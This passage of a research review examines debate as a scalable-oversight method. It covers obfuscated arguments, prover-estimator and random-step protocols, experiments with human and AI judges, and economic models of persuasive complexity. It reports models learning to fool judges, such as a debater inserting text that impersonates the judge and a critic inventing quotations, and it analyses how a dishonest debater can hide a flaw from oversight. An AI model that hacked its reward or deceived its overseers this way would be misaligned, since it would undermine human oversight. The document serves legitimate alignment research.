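*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol. In reply, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. The example above supports her, because under this protocol Bob can use the same probabilities to beat both an obfuscated argument and a sound argument that depends on every step.

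The first version of the theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) had already relied on the forthcoming protocol to outline how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. They listed the absence of obfuscated arguments as one of the requirements and noted that the protocol would need an assumption about stability.

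### Picking a step at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that Chen, Li and Xun later designed with Brown-Cohen. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to mistakes in individual subclaims, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process until the judge can decide.

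Bob can choose a subclaim to check if he understands how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, because that tells him how probable it should be that he picks each one. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is wrong, or even how likely each one is to be true. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be wrong, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of catching her. If she had said that 50 of the 99 supported it, a single wrong paper could reverse the majority, and his chance might be only 2%.

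These chances are 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest number for which Alice's split would be stable if her answers were true. With d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate. The table applies this bound to three levels, where each split produces 99 subclaims of the same kind.

| What Alice says at each level | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a wrong subclaim, at least | Average number of debates needed to catch a lie, at most |
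|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and all 99 are true | 1.98 | 51% | 8 |
| A majority is enough, and 66 are true | 3.88 | 26% | 58 |
| A majority is enough, and 50 are true | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
| All 99 are needed, and all are true | 99 | 1% | 970,299 |

There are 99³, or 970,299, subclaims at the bottom level. If Alice's claim needs all of them to be true, picking subclaims at random is no better on average than checking them one by one. If she relies on two-thirds majorities, catching her takes 58 debates on average, and about 270 debates give a 99% chance of doing so.

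Like prover-estimator debate, this reduces the work Bob must do to find the flawed step, but it gives the judge more to do. Each debate ends with a human decision, so repeating the debate 270 times requires 270 decisions, whereas doubly-efficient debate requires only one. Li and colleagues mention that the judge could return to one decision by using the doubly-efficient method, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree of subclaims.

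Their guarantees are stronger than those for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question rather than on average. An honest Alice must still be able to answer her own subclaims and find an argument that isn't too sensitive.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reaching the right verdict with probability 1 − e, whatever the human answers turn out to be, requires at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d of those answers. This total includes both the answers Bob looks up and the judge's own decisions, so shifting work from the judge to Bob doesn't reduce it.

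Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough, or robust enough, for a random search to find a flaw. This model makes their idea precise, and the idea holds within it.

Li and colleagues describe a method by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that drops the second debater and has a single system prove its answer to the judge. It works if the answer would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it, which is a special case of low sensitivity. It also works if the human judgements follow a certain kind of algebraic pattern. The lower bound doesn't apply in that case because the pattern lets a checker learn about some judgements from others. Unlike recursive debate, the method needs the whole computation to be laid out at the start.

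A judge could in principle avoid the lower bound if she knew how human judgement works internally, since protocols for ordinary computer programs become much more powerful when the checker can read the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could know this about human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would help.

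## Experiments with human and AI debaters

The 2019 debates at OpenAI began as free text. Two people took turns writing up to 350 characters each about a physics problem, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy after seeing only the question, and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They gave up on this plan partly because the workers rushed. Debates stayed unreliable even when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on them.

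The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. An effect that large would be obvious without a big statistical comparison, so the team could change the rules quickly. But neither the 2019 nor the 2020 write-up gives an accuracy rate, or even the number of debates.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. The team wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight would settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because they had videos of what a slinky does but couldn't easily find a convincing explanation.

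### Closing off the easy tricks

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or respond with another question. The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, both raised objections to the other's claims, and the next round focused on one disputed objection. The judge decided the debate on the final round, which was meant to concern a single narrow claim.

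The limit of 250 characters per argument made ambiguity a bigger problem. In the iceberg problem, the dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning helped defend the claim being challenged.

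The team responded by adding cross-examination, which let the honest debater question a copy of her opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy wouldn't know which claim she was now attacking. If it stuck to one meaning, she could attack whichever claim was false under that meaning. If its answers varied, she could show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the question.

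Cross-examination seemed to help, but not with an argument whose own author couldn't find the flaw. Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, under which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. That suggested higher pressure at one pipe, and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

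She might have won by pointing to the perpetual motion machine. But the team wanted each debate to depend on one small claim, because they doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments in a field they didn't understand.

### The 2020 arguments

In the next round, Barnes and Christiano again used researchers and hired contractors as debaters. Crowd workers again judged poorly at first, so the team screened for careful people who didn't already know the physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

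Barnes and Christiano published three deliberately obfuscated arguments as trees of claims, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They also published parts of honest arguments for comparison, and these didn't look much better. With less than half of each tree written out, there were already around 30 claims. The largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a claim at the end of a branch was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. In another honest argument, about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one claim, because the argument's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support that claim.

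Barnes and Christiano had no fix. They concluded that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to verify by debate, and they turned to ways of trusting what a model has learned from data without debating each case.

One reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments. The reply was "not systematically", so the experiments did not measure how much effort it takes to find a flaw. The same reader wondered whether the problem was specific to physics. Another reader doubted that most bad arguments work this way, since people with opposed worldviews often disagree about what counts as a flawed step.

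Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these debates, and take this as a sign that debaters may tend towards it. That seems fair for the Bernoulli argument, which Barnes hadn't set out to obfuscate, but less convincing for the later trees, whose writers knew what they were trying to build. Barnes and Christiano also thought obfuscation was less obviously useful in free text, where a dishonest debater has easier tricks.

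### A test of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is meant to defeat such arguments by asking the opponent to give probabilities instead of finding the flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play it, in what they describe as the first end-to-end test. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and much stronger models ruled on the final subclaims. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information, and they didn't become more truthful.

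This is weak evidence about whether the protocol could work with capable debaters. The theorem behind the protocol doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but an experiment with such a small model can't settle that.

Guan and Hou also expected any competent reader to be able to answer the questions. The set-up did not make the prover's flaws hard to find, so the experiment tests whether the incentives persist through training more than whether the protocol overcomes obfuscation.

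### Longer critiques and extra turns

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind came closer to testing the effect of length. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model to play both sides of a debate about competition-style mathematics problems. One side, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, criticises it. A weaker model then judges whether Alice's final answer is right. The judge does not improve during training, and it solves about 67% of the problems on its own.

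When Alice trained without Bob, the critic, she learned to fool the judge. One trick was to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did this almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the team rewarded her directly for correct answers. Bob's effect on the peak was small, but he mostly prevented the drop in accuracy that followed it when she trained without him.

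These results depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every time, so he must have won many debates in which Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues think training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the debaters. But the word limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

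So length can help a dishonest debater, though for a different reason than in the physics debates. Kenton and colleagues attribute Bob's success to the judge's bias towards longer text. Bob's critiques could succeed even if Alice could find their flaws, and in the main version of the game she had no chance to reply anyway.

Letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the judge was weak. To weaken the judge, the team switched off its private reasoning and kept its written response under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Bob then made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference.

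Shorter steps didn't help. In a version without Bob, Kenton and colleagues had Alice write her solution in numbered steps of limited length, which one might expect to make each step easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower than without the numbered steps, then fell quickly. They suspect that the formatting took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics.

They also told Alice to give wrong answers, which is the closest the experiment came to deliberate obfuscation. At first she did this crudely, making unexplained leaps in logic, and sometimes revealed her instructions. During training, she then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, so these runs never produced a carefully hidden flaw.

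Another of their tests separates knowing that a solution is wrong from persuading the judge. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when the team trained him on the true answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. The honest debaters in 2020 also knew more than they could convey, but Bob's difficulty may come from a stubborn or inconsistent judge.

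### When a critic makes the judge check less

Adding an opponent doesn't always make a judge more careful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge that can see the whole problem decides whether the answer is right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

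They score judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones and has a maximum of 100.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
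| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, though the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once a critic had spoken, the share of cases in which the judge verified anything also fell by tens of percentage points, because the judge summarised the disagreement instead of testing it. Because they have only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

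This matters for the effort of checking because the judge checked less when it had somebody else's opinion to report, even though no step had become harder to check.

Where debate worked, the critic could point to something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails. Such an input proves the program wrong, so the honest side doesn't have to find the faulty line. The perpetual motion argument might have worked the same way in the Bernoulli debate. Programming problems are therefore an easy test for debate, since one failure is enough to reject an answer and the judge may be able to confirm it quickly.

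Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, which fits Kenton and colleagues' result for their normal judge. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train the debaters, so their critics couldn't learn the kind of bluffing that made a reply useful with the weakened judge.

Elasky and colleagues cite work outside debate by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are better critics. In none of the debate experiments described here did researchers plant a single flaw in a long argument and measure how often the opponent found it, which would be the most direct test of the obfuscated arguments problem.

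### Human judges and the time they spend

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) again used human judges, but with AI debaters, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over one pair, taking three turns each. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

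Carro and colleagues divided 507 participants among five conditions. In the debate condition, which had 92 participants if the reported percentages are a guide, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy condition, where a single model argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but some of it may reflect the low starting point, since guessing would give 50%.

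AI judges gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues asked debaters to keep each turn within 100 words to hold people's attention. They didn't vary this limit, so the experiment can't show whether longer arguments would have misled more judges. Results from the 2019 judges who spent an hour hint that extra time isn't enough, but those debates had no comparison group with less time.

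A useful experiment would record how long a judge spends on each step and how often she gets it wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical account of how a person could verify a model's claims, needs similar numbers. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and both rates must be supplied for each application. The debate experiments report whether the final verdict was right, which doesn't show how much effort each check took.

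### Access to the text and stronger debaters

Much of the earlier evidence comes from QuALITY debates in which the debaters could read a story and the judge saw only short quotations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review from Google DeepMind, reports that the first short debates of this kind didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later ones did better, but without hidden information, debate didn't significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. Elasky and colleagues also report that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding relevant evidence for the judge, which is different from finding a flaw in an argument she can already see.

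Hiding evidence works when nobody opposes it. In the human experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. The judge had no second expert to point out that evidence.

The effect of stronger debaters also depends on whether they have an opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more. The judge may partly explain that result. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* says that the AI judge in one such comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With a better-calibrated judge, debate was the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy. That claim is based on the experiment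 in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters against copies of themselves. The Google DeepMind review puts the gain at about 4%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that in debate the overseer's performance rose with its general ability, while the performance of the system trying to get past it stayed constant. Elasky and colleagues add that debate had the highest success rate of the study's four oversight games at a fixed gap in strength, though success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. The debate set-up assumes that the two debaters oppose each other.

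### More than two models

The phrase "multi-agent debate" often refers to a procedure in which models read each other's answers in turn, revise their own, and take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge. In a group that is trying to agree on the best answer, no member wins by hiding a flaw from the others, so studies of adding members provide little evidence about how an extra opponent would affect obfuscation in a judged debate.

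Carro and colleagues compared panels of three and seven AI judges who discussed a debate after reading it. When all the judges were copies of one model, accuracy after discussion was 50.0% with three judges and 48.1% with seven. With a mixture of models, it was 63.1% with three and 64.3% with seven. Neither difference between panel sizes was statistically significant.

When Carro and colleagues required panels of three identical judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to adopt the majority view. In panels of identical judges that didn't have to reach a consensus, a correct minority gave way more often than a mistaken one. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

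A cooperative format may still help a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two consultants work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 as the consultants, the cooperative method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find an agreed answer easier to verify than a contest between sophisticated arguments. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the quality of a consensus depends on both consultants being willing to be honest.

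The judged debates in all these 2026 experiments have two sides. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also uses two-sided debates, in which one model accuses the culprit in a detective story and the other accuses an innocent suspect. The CFPB compared buyers' mistakes when there were two sellers and when there were four, but none of these experiments compares judges' accuracy when there are two opposed debaters and when there are three or more.

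## Does a debater gain from costly checking in the way a seller does?

A dishonest debater can gain when arguments are hard to check, but mostly in a different way from a seller. A complicated price list uses up the buyer's time, while a long argument mainly uses up the opponent's, because the opponent has to find the error before the judge can look at it.

| In a market | In a debate | Where the match fails |
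|---|---|---|
| A price the buyer doesn't know | An error the judge hasn't found | Reading a whole fee list reveals the price, but checking one step reveals almost nothing about the others |
| Delay at a seller | Length of an argument | The buyer bears the delay, but the opponent bears most of the length |
| A second price quote | A further check | A buyer sees one offer at a time, but a judge has heard both debaters before she decides |
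| Informed buyers | Checks that cost the judge nothing, such as an automatic test of a program | Informed buyers leave other buyers confused, but a free check that finds an error settles the debate |
| A confused buyer's random choice | A verdict from a judge who can't tell who is right | All sellers can profit from confusion, but only one debater can win |

### Who does the searching

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of one AI system, the author, that writes a large change to a program, and a second, the reviewer, that checks it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing through it, so the reviewer challenges a single call to a software library. The author quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version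 without understanding the rest of the code.

A buyer comparing bank accounts has no such reviewer. A bank could advertise a rival's hidden charges, but sellers in Carlin's model and in Ellison and Wolitzky's choose only their own prices and complexity.

A reviewer keeps the judge's work small however long the argument gets. In the circuit debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, if Alice doubles the length of her computation, the judge reads one more bit, but Bob has twice as much to search. Their measure leaves out the length of the transcript. They show that a debate in which the judge reads ℓ bits never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds, but that limit is still about eight million rounds when ℓ is 23.

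A model with made-up numbers illustrates how much Bob's search is worth to the judge. Alice's argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. Each step takes the judge a minute to check, and she would give up an hour to avoid a wrong verdict. If Bob always names the false step when there is one, she needs only a minute, however many steps the argument has.

Without Bob, she has to check the steps herself. Checking them all removes a 50% chance of a wrong verdict, which is worth 30 minutes to her. Checking an argument with N steps takes about 0.75N minutes on average, because she can stop when she finds the false one. She will therefore check an argument of up to 39 steps. If it is longer, she does best to guess without checking any.

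An obfuscated argument puts her in the same position even with Bob there. Each step still takes a minute to check, but Bob can't say which one to look at. So Alice doesn't have to make the steps harder to check, as long as she makes the flawed one harder for Bob to find.

### When the judge's own time matters

The judge's time matters most when there is no opposing debater to help her. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* deals with this case, in which the judge questions a single model about its answer. The model's replies can steer her away from the error, so the guarantee needs checks with a known chance of catching a false claim whatever the model says. If the answer is a conference schedule, for example, she might pick one requirement at random and check whether the schedule violates it.

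More checks aren't always better, because each one is another chance for a person to reject a true claim by mistake. Freivalds' check, for example, tests a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time. Suppose the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks. With five checks, a wrong product passes all of them about 3% of the time at most, and a correct one passes 95% of the time. With twenty checks, wrong products almost never pass, but correct ones pass only 82% of the time. If her total effort is fixed, more checks also leave less effort for each one, so she will probably make mistakes more often.

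Even when an opponent names one step, the judge may need more of the transcript to understand it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge sometimes has to derive a result independently, which is much harder than spotting a local error and reduces debate's theoretical advantage.

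A fixed time budget creates another problem. If the judge has ten minutes and the rules don't limit length, Alice's argument can take up all ten before the judge gets to Bob's objection. In this case, a long argument does work like a slow visit to a shop. Giving each debater the same number of words would solve this.

### A confused judge and two debaters

In another illustrative model, the judge is confused with probability γ and then picks a debater at random. Otherwise she sides with the honest one. The honest debater therefore wins with probability 1 − γ/2 and the dishonest one with probability γ/2, so only the dishonest debater gains when confusion becomes more likely.

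If γ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 90% to 80% and the dishonest one's rises from 10% to 20%. For the two shops that pay 10 for a good and serve 100 buyers, an increase from 20 to 40 confused buyers raises each shop's profit from 100 to 200. Both shops gain from the extra confusion, but the honest debater loses from it and so has a reason to fight it.

For a single debater or seller, though, the incentive is much the same. Suppose a debater would win with probability w if the judge weren't confused. Her overall chance of winning is (1 − γ)w + γ/2, so confusion helps her when w is below one half. In Carlin's model with two sellers, a seller gains from making its price complex when its chance of being cheaper is below one half. But each seller picks its price at random, so each is sometimes the more expensive one, and both earn more on average when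 buyers are confused.

The formula also shows that an honest debater can have a reason to obfuscate. If a common misconception leads clear-headed judges to the wrong answer 60% of the time, confusing a judge into guessing at random raises the honest debater's chance of winning from 40% to 50%.

A confused judge may pick the honest debater less than half the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that in classic protocols a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, which lets a dishonest debater force a draw with an obfuscated argument. A draw corresponds to γ = 1, where each side wins half the time. In the recursive debate with 100 steps, the dishonest debater did better than a draw, winning 99 times out of 100.

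The judge could adopt a different rule for cases in which Bob insists there is a flaw but can't find it. Let s be the probability that she sides with Alice in such a case. She is right with probability s if the argument is sound and 1 − s if it isn't. If half of these arguments are sound, she is right half the time whatever s is, so trusting them all is no more accurate than rejecting them all. If more than half are sound, her best rule is to trust them all, which gives dishonest debaters a reason to write more arguments whose flaws Bob can't find.

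### Tired judges and hard first steps

Both of Ellison and Wolitzky's mechanisms, shortage of time and signal-jamming, could affect a judge, but neither would work quite as it does on a shopper.

Fatigue makes checking less attractive. In the example where a judge without an opponent will check up to 39 steps, if fatigue makes each check as burdensome as if it took three seconds longer than the last, she will check a whole argument only if it has 25 steps or fewer.

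But a long argument can deter her from checking even if she never gets tired. With 100 steps, her first check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding an error, so the check is worth only 18 seconds of her time but takes a minute. With 1,000 steps, it is worth less than two seconds. Alice can therefore deter checking by making the next check less useful, whereas a seller in Ellison and Wolitzky's model has to make the next visit more burdensome.

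A seller can gain by tiring a buyer because she still buys from him, but a judge worn out by one debater can choose the other. Tiring the judge helps a debater only if the judge tends to accept arguments that nobody has refuted. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the person instead rejects any claim that hasn't passed enough checks by the last round. A dishonest model then gains nothing by wearing her out, but a true claim that needs many checks can be rejected too if the rounds run out first.

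With signal-jamming, a judge who struggles with Alice's first step may decide that the whole subject is too hard to check, much as a buyer kept waiting by one builder expects the others to be slow. Alice could start with a difficult but sound step for this reason.

Bob can prove to the judge that the subject isn't hopeless by showing her an easy step. A rival builder can't respond this way, because the buyer decides whether to stop before she has met him. Every seller in that model also has to add delay, but an honest debater usually wants the judge to keep checking and so has no such reason to pad her argument. Signal-jamming therefore seems most likely to matter when the judge hears only one side, or when Bob has no easy step to offer.

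### Would better tools just lead to longer arguments?

In Ellison and Wolitzky's model where delay costs sellers nothing, sellers can respond to faster search by adding more delay, so prices don't fall. A debater could similarly respond to faster checking by adding steps. If Alice has no opponent and a new tool halves the time the judge needs for each step, the judge will check up to 79 steps instead of 39, but Alice can then write 80.

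This cancels the benefit completely only if Alice can lengthen her argument with little effort, without hitting a word limit or making the judge suspicious. The extra steps must also look sound, and the tool must not help Bob find the false step. If the rules limited arguments to 60 steps, the judge would now check them all, so Alice could not hide a false step among them.

The judge may gain even if dishonest debaters respond by making their arguments longer, because she can now verify honest arguments of 40 to 79 steps, which used to be too long for her to check.

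A tool that checks every step automatically would change more than one that only makes each check faster. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power, both debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws, so no clever debate rules would be needed. In the discussion below their post, a reader suggests letting debaters quote from each other's full write-ups, and the person replying says this is close to how people would run debates in practice. But writing everything out works only if the argument is short enough, and the time needed grows with its length. If the full argument is astronomically long, making each check faster doesn't help much.

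### Complexity before a certifier

In the economic models closest to a judge's situation, someone decides whether to approve a proposal. In *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012), a sender, such as a bank seeking a rating for a new security, wants a certifier's approval. The sender knows whether the product is good or bad and chooses how complex to make the report. A more complex report takes more effort to understand. The certifier sees how complex the report is, decides how well to understand it, and then approves or rejects the product on imperfect evidence.

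In this model, a bad sender copies a good sender's level of complexity. If reports on good products had a distinctive level, the certifier would approve every report at that level, and bad senders would start using it too. Perez-Richet and Prady assume that bad senders can always do this. As long as senders don't randomise, both types therefore choose the same level, and the certifier learns nothing about quality from it.

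The level they choose depends on what the certifier would do without reading the report. The table shows this for a case in which wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally costly. The certifier's evidence is a score with a standard deviation of 1. With better understanding, the score averages 0.8 for good products and −0.8 for bad ones. With worse understanding, the averages are 0.4 and −0.4. (The approval rates are calculated from Perez-Richet and Prady's formulas.)

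| Share of products that are good | Certifier's understanding | Good products approved | Bad products approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Better | 95% | 53% |
| 80% | Worse | 98% | 91% |
| 50% | Better | 79% | 21% |
| 50% | Worse | 66% | 34% |
| 20% | Better | 47% | 5% |
| 20% | Worse | 9% | 2% |

When 80% of products are good, a certifier who understands less relies more on that fact and approves almost everything. Bad senders gain most from this, but good senders gain slightly too. When only 20% are good, she rejects almost everything she doesn't understand, so senders of both types want to be clear.

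Perez-Richet and Prady focus on the equilibrium that good senders prefer, because bad senders have to copy them or be recognised as bad. In that equilibrium, reports can be more complex than the level that comes naturally to a good sender only if the certifier leans towards approval, and even then they may not be. If she could understand the report well enough for the average scores to be 2 and −2, she would approve 99% of good products in the 80% case, and good senders would prefer clarity.

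A debate between one right answer and one wrong one resembles the 50% rows, where confusion helps the dishonest side and hurts the honest one. A person reviewing a single AI system that is usually right is closer to the 80% rows. There, an honest system could also gain by being hard to follow, and training that rewards approval might teach it to write that way. That is a reason to keep an opposing debater even when most of a system's answers are correct.

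### When trust makes proposals more complex

*The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models a designer who chooses a product's quality as well as its complexity. A buyer accepts the product if she thinks it is good enough. She gets a signal of its quality that is sometimes wrong, and complexity makes it wrong more often. If the buyer accepts, the designer earns more from a bad product than from a good one.

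Suppose a voter is 90% sure that a tax reform is good and will support any reform she thinks has at least a 50% chance of being good. If she misreads simple proposals 5% of the time, an unfavourable reading lowers her confidence to 32% and she votes no. If she misreads complex ones 20% of the time, an unfavourable reading lowers it only to 69%, so she votes yes either way. Complexity therefore raises the chance that she votes for a good reform from 95% to 100%, and for a bad one from 5% to 100%.

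If she is only 10% sure, the incentives reverse. She rejects a complex proposal however she reads it, but a favourable reading of a simple one raises her confidence to 68%. Even the author of a bad reform then prefers to write simply, because there is a 5% chance that she will misread it in his favour. (These examples assume that complexity itself tells her nothing, which is true when good and bad proposals are equally likely to be complex.)

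Asriyan and colleagues find that all designers simplify when trust is low and all add complexity when it is high. Good designers simplify while bad ones add complexity only when trust is at an intermediate level. A buyer can therefore learn something from complexity only when she is unsure about the designer.

Her trust also affects what designers offer. If she trusted them completely, they would all sell her bad products, so in equilibrium she can't. When designers' interests come closer to hers, products eventually become better and more complex, because she has more reason to trust the designers. When her alternatives get worse, products become more complex and worse, because she is less choosy. Competition makes products simpler and better, because it improves her alternatives.

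A judge in a debate can reject one debater's answer and take the other's, so she can be choosy. A person who has to act on a single system's advice has a worse alternative, so under this model she should expect more complexity and more bad advice.

### Can a judge treat complexity as a warning?

If honest debaters always kept their arguments simple, a judge could distrust anyone who didn't. Asriyan and colleagues describe a case in which this reasoning works for products. If simplifying a product lets the buyer see its quality perfectly, every designer with a good product simplifies it, and the buyer can conclude that any unclear product is bad. Designers then offer only good, simple products. A debate about a program might come close to this case if an automatic test could settle every disputed claim.

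But an honest debater can't always be simple, as the long honest arguments in the physics debates showed. Barnes and Christiano considered another possible sign of obfuscation, a mismatch between the argument and the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. Honest arguments can have this mismatch too, because an expert may reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts, then have to build a different argument that a layperson can follow.

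So length may be only weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 80% of dishonest arguments and 60% of honest ones run to more than a hundred steps. A judge who starts with even odds and sees a long argument should raise her estimate that it is dishonest from 50% to 57%. If she rejected every long argument, she would reject 60% of honest arguments, and dishonest debaters could switch to shorter arguments where those were still hard to check.

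According to a reply in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post, the obfuscated argument only has to look unsuspicious to the judge, not to an expert. Bob may see that something is wrong with how Alice set up the problem, but his suspicion doesn't help if he can't explain it.

One reader suggests that Bob could start a separate debate about whether Alice's argument is of this kind. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step but probably won't always work. Bob's reason might be that, in his experience of solving many physics problems, Alice's approach tends to make them messy. He may have no step-by-step argument for this that a judge could check.

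## Would more debaters make flaws harder to find?

More debaters can make a flaw harder or easier to find, depending mainly on whether the new debaters are honest. A dishonest one gives the judge more to untangle, while an honest one can help look for the error. Carlin's result that complexity rises with the number of sellers doesn't settle the question. In his model, confused buyers divide equally among sellers, and any seller may turn out to prefer confusion. The result relies on both features, and most debates lack them.

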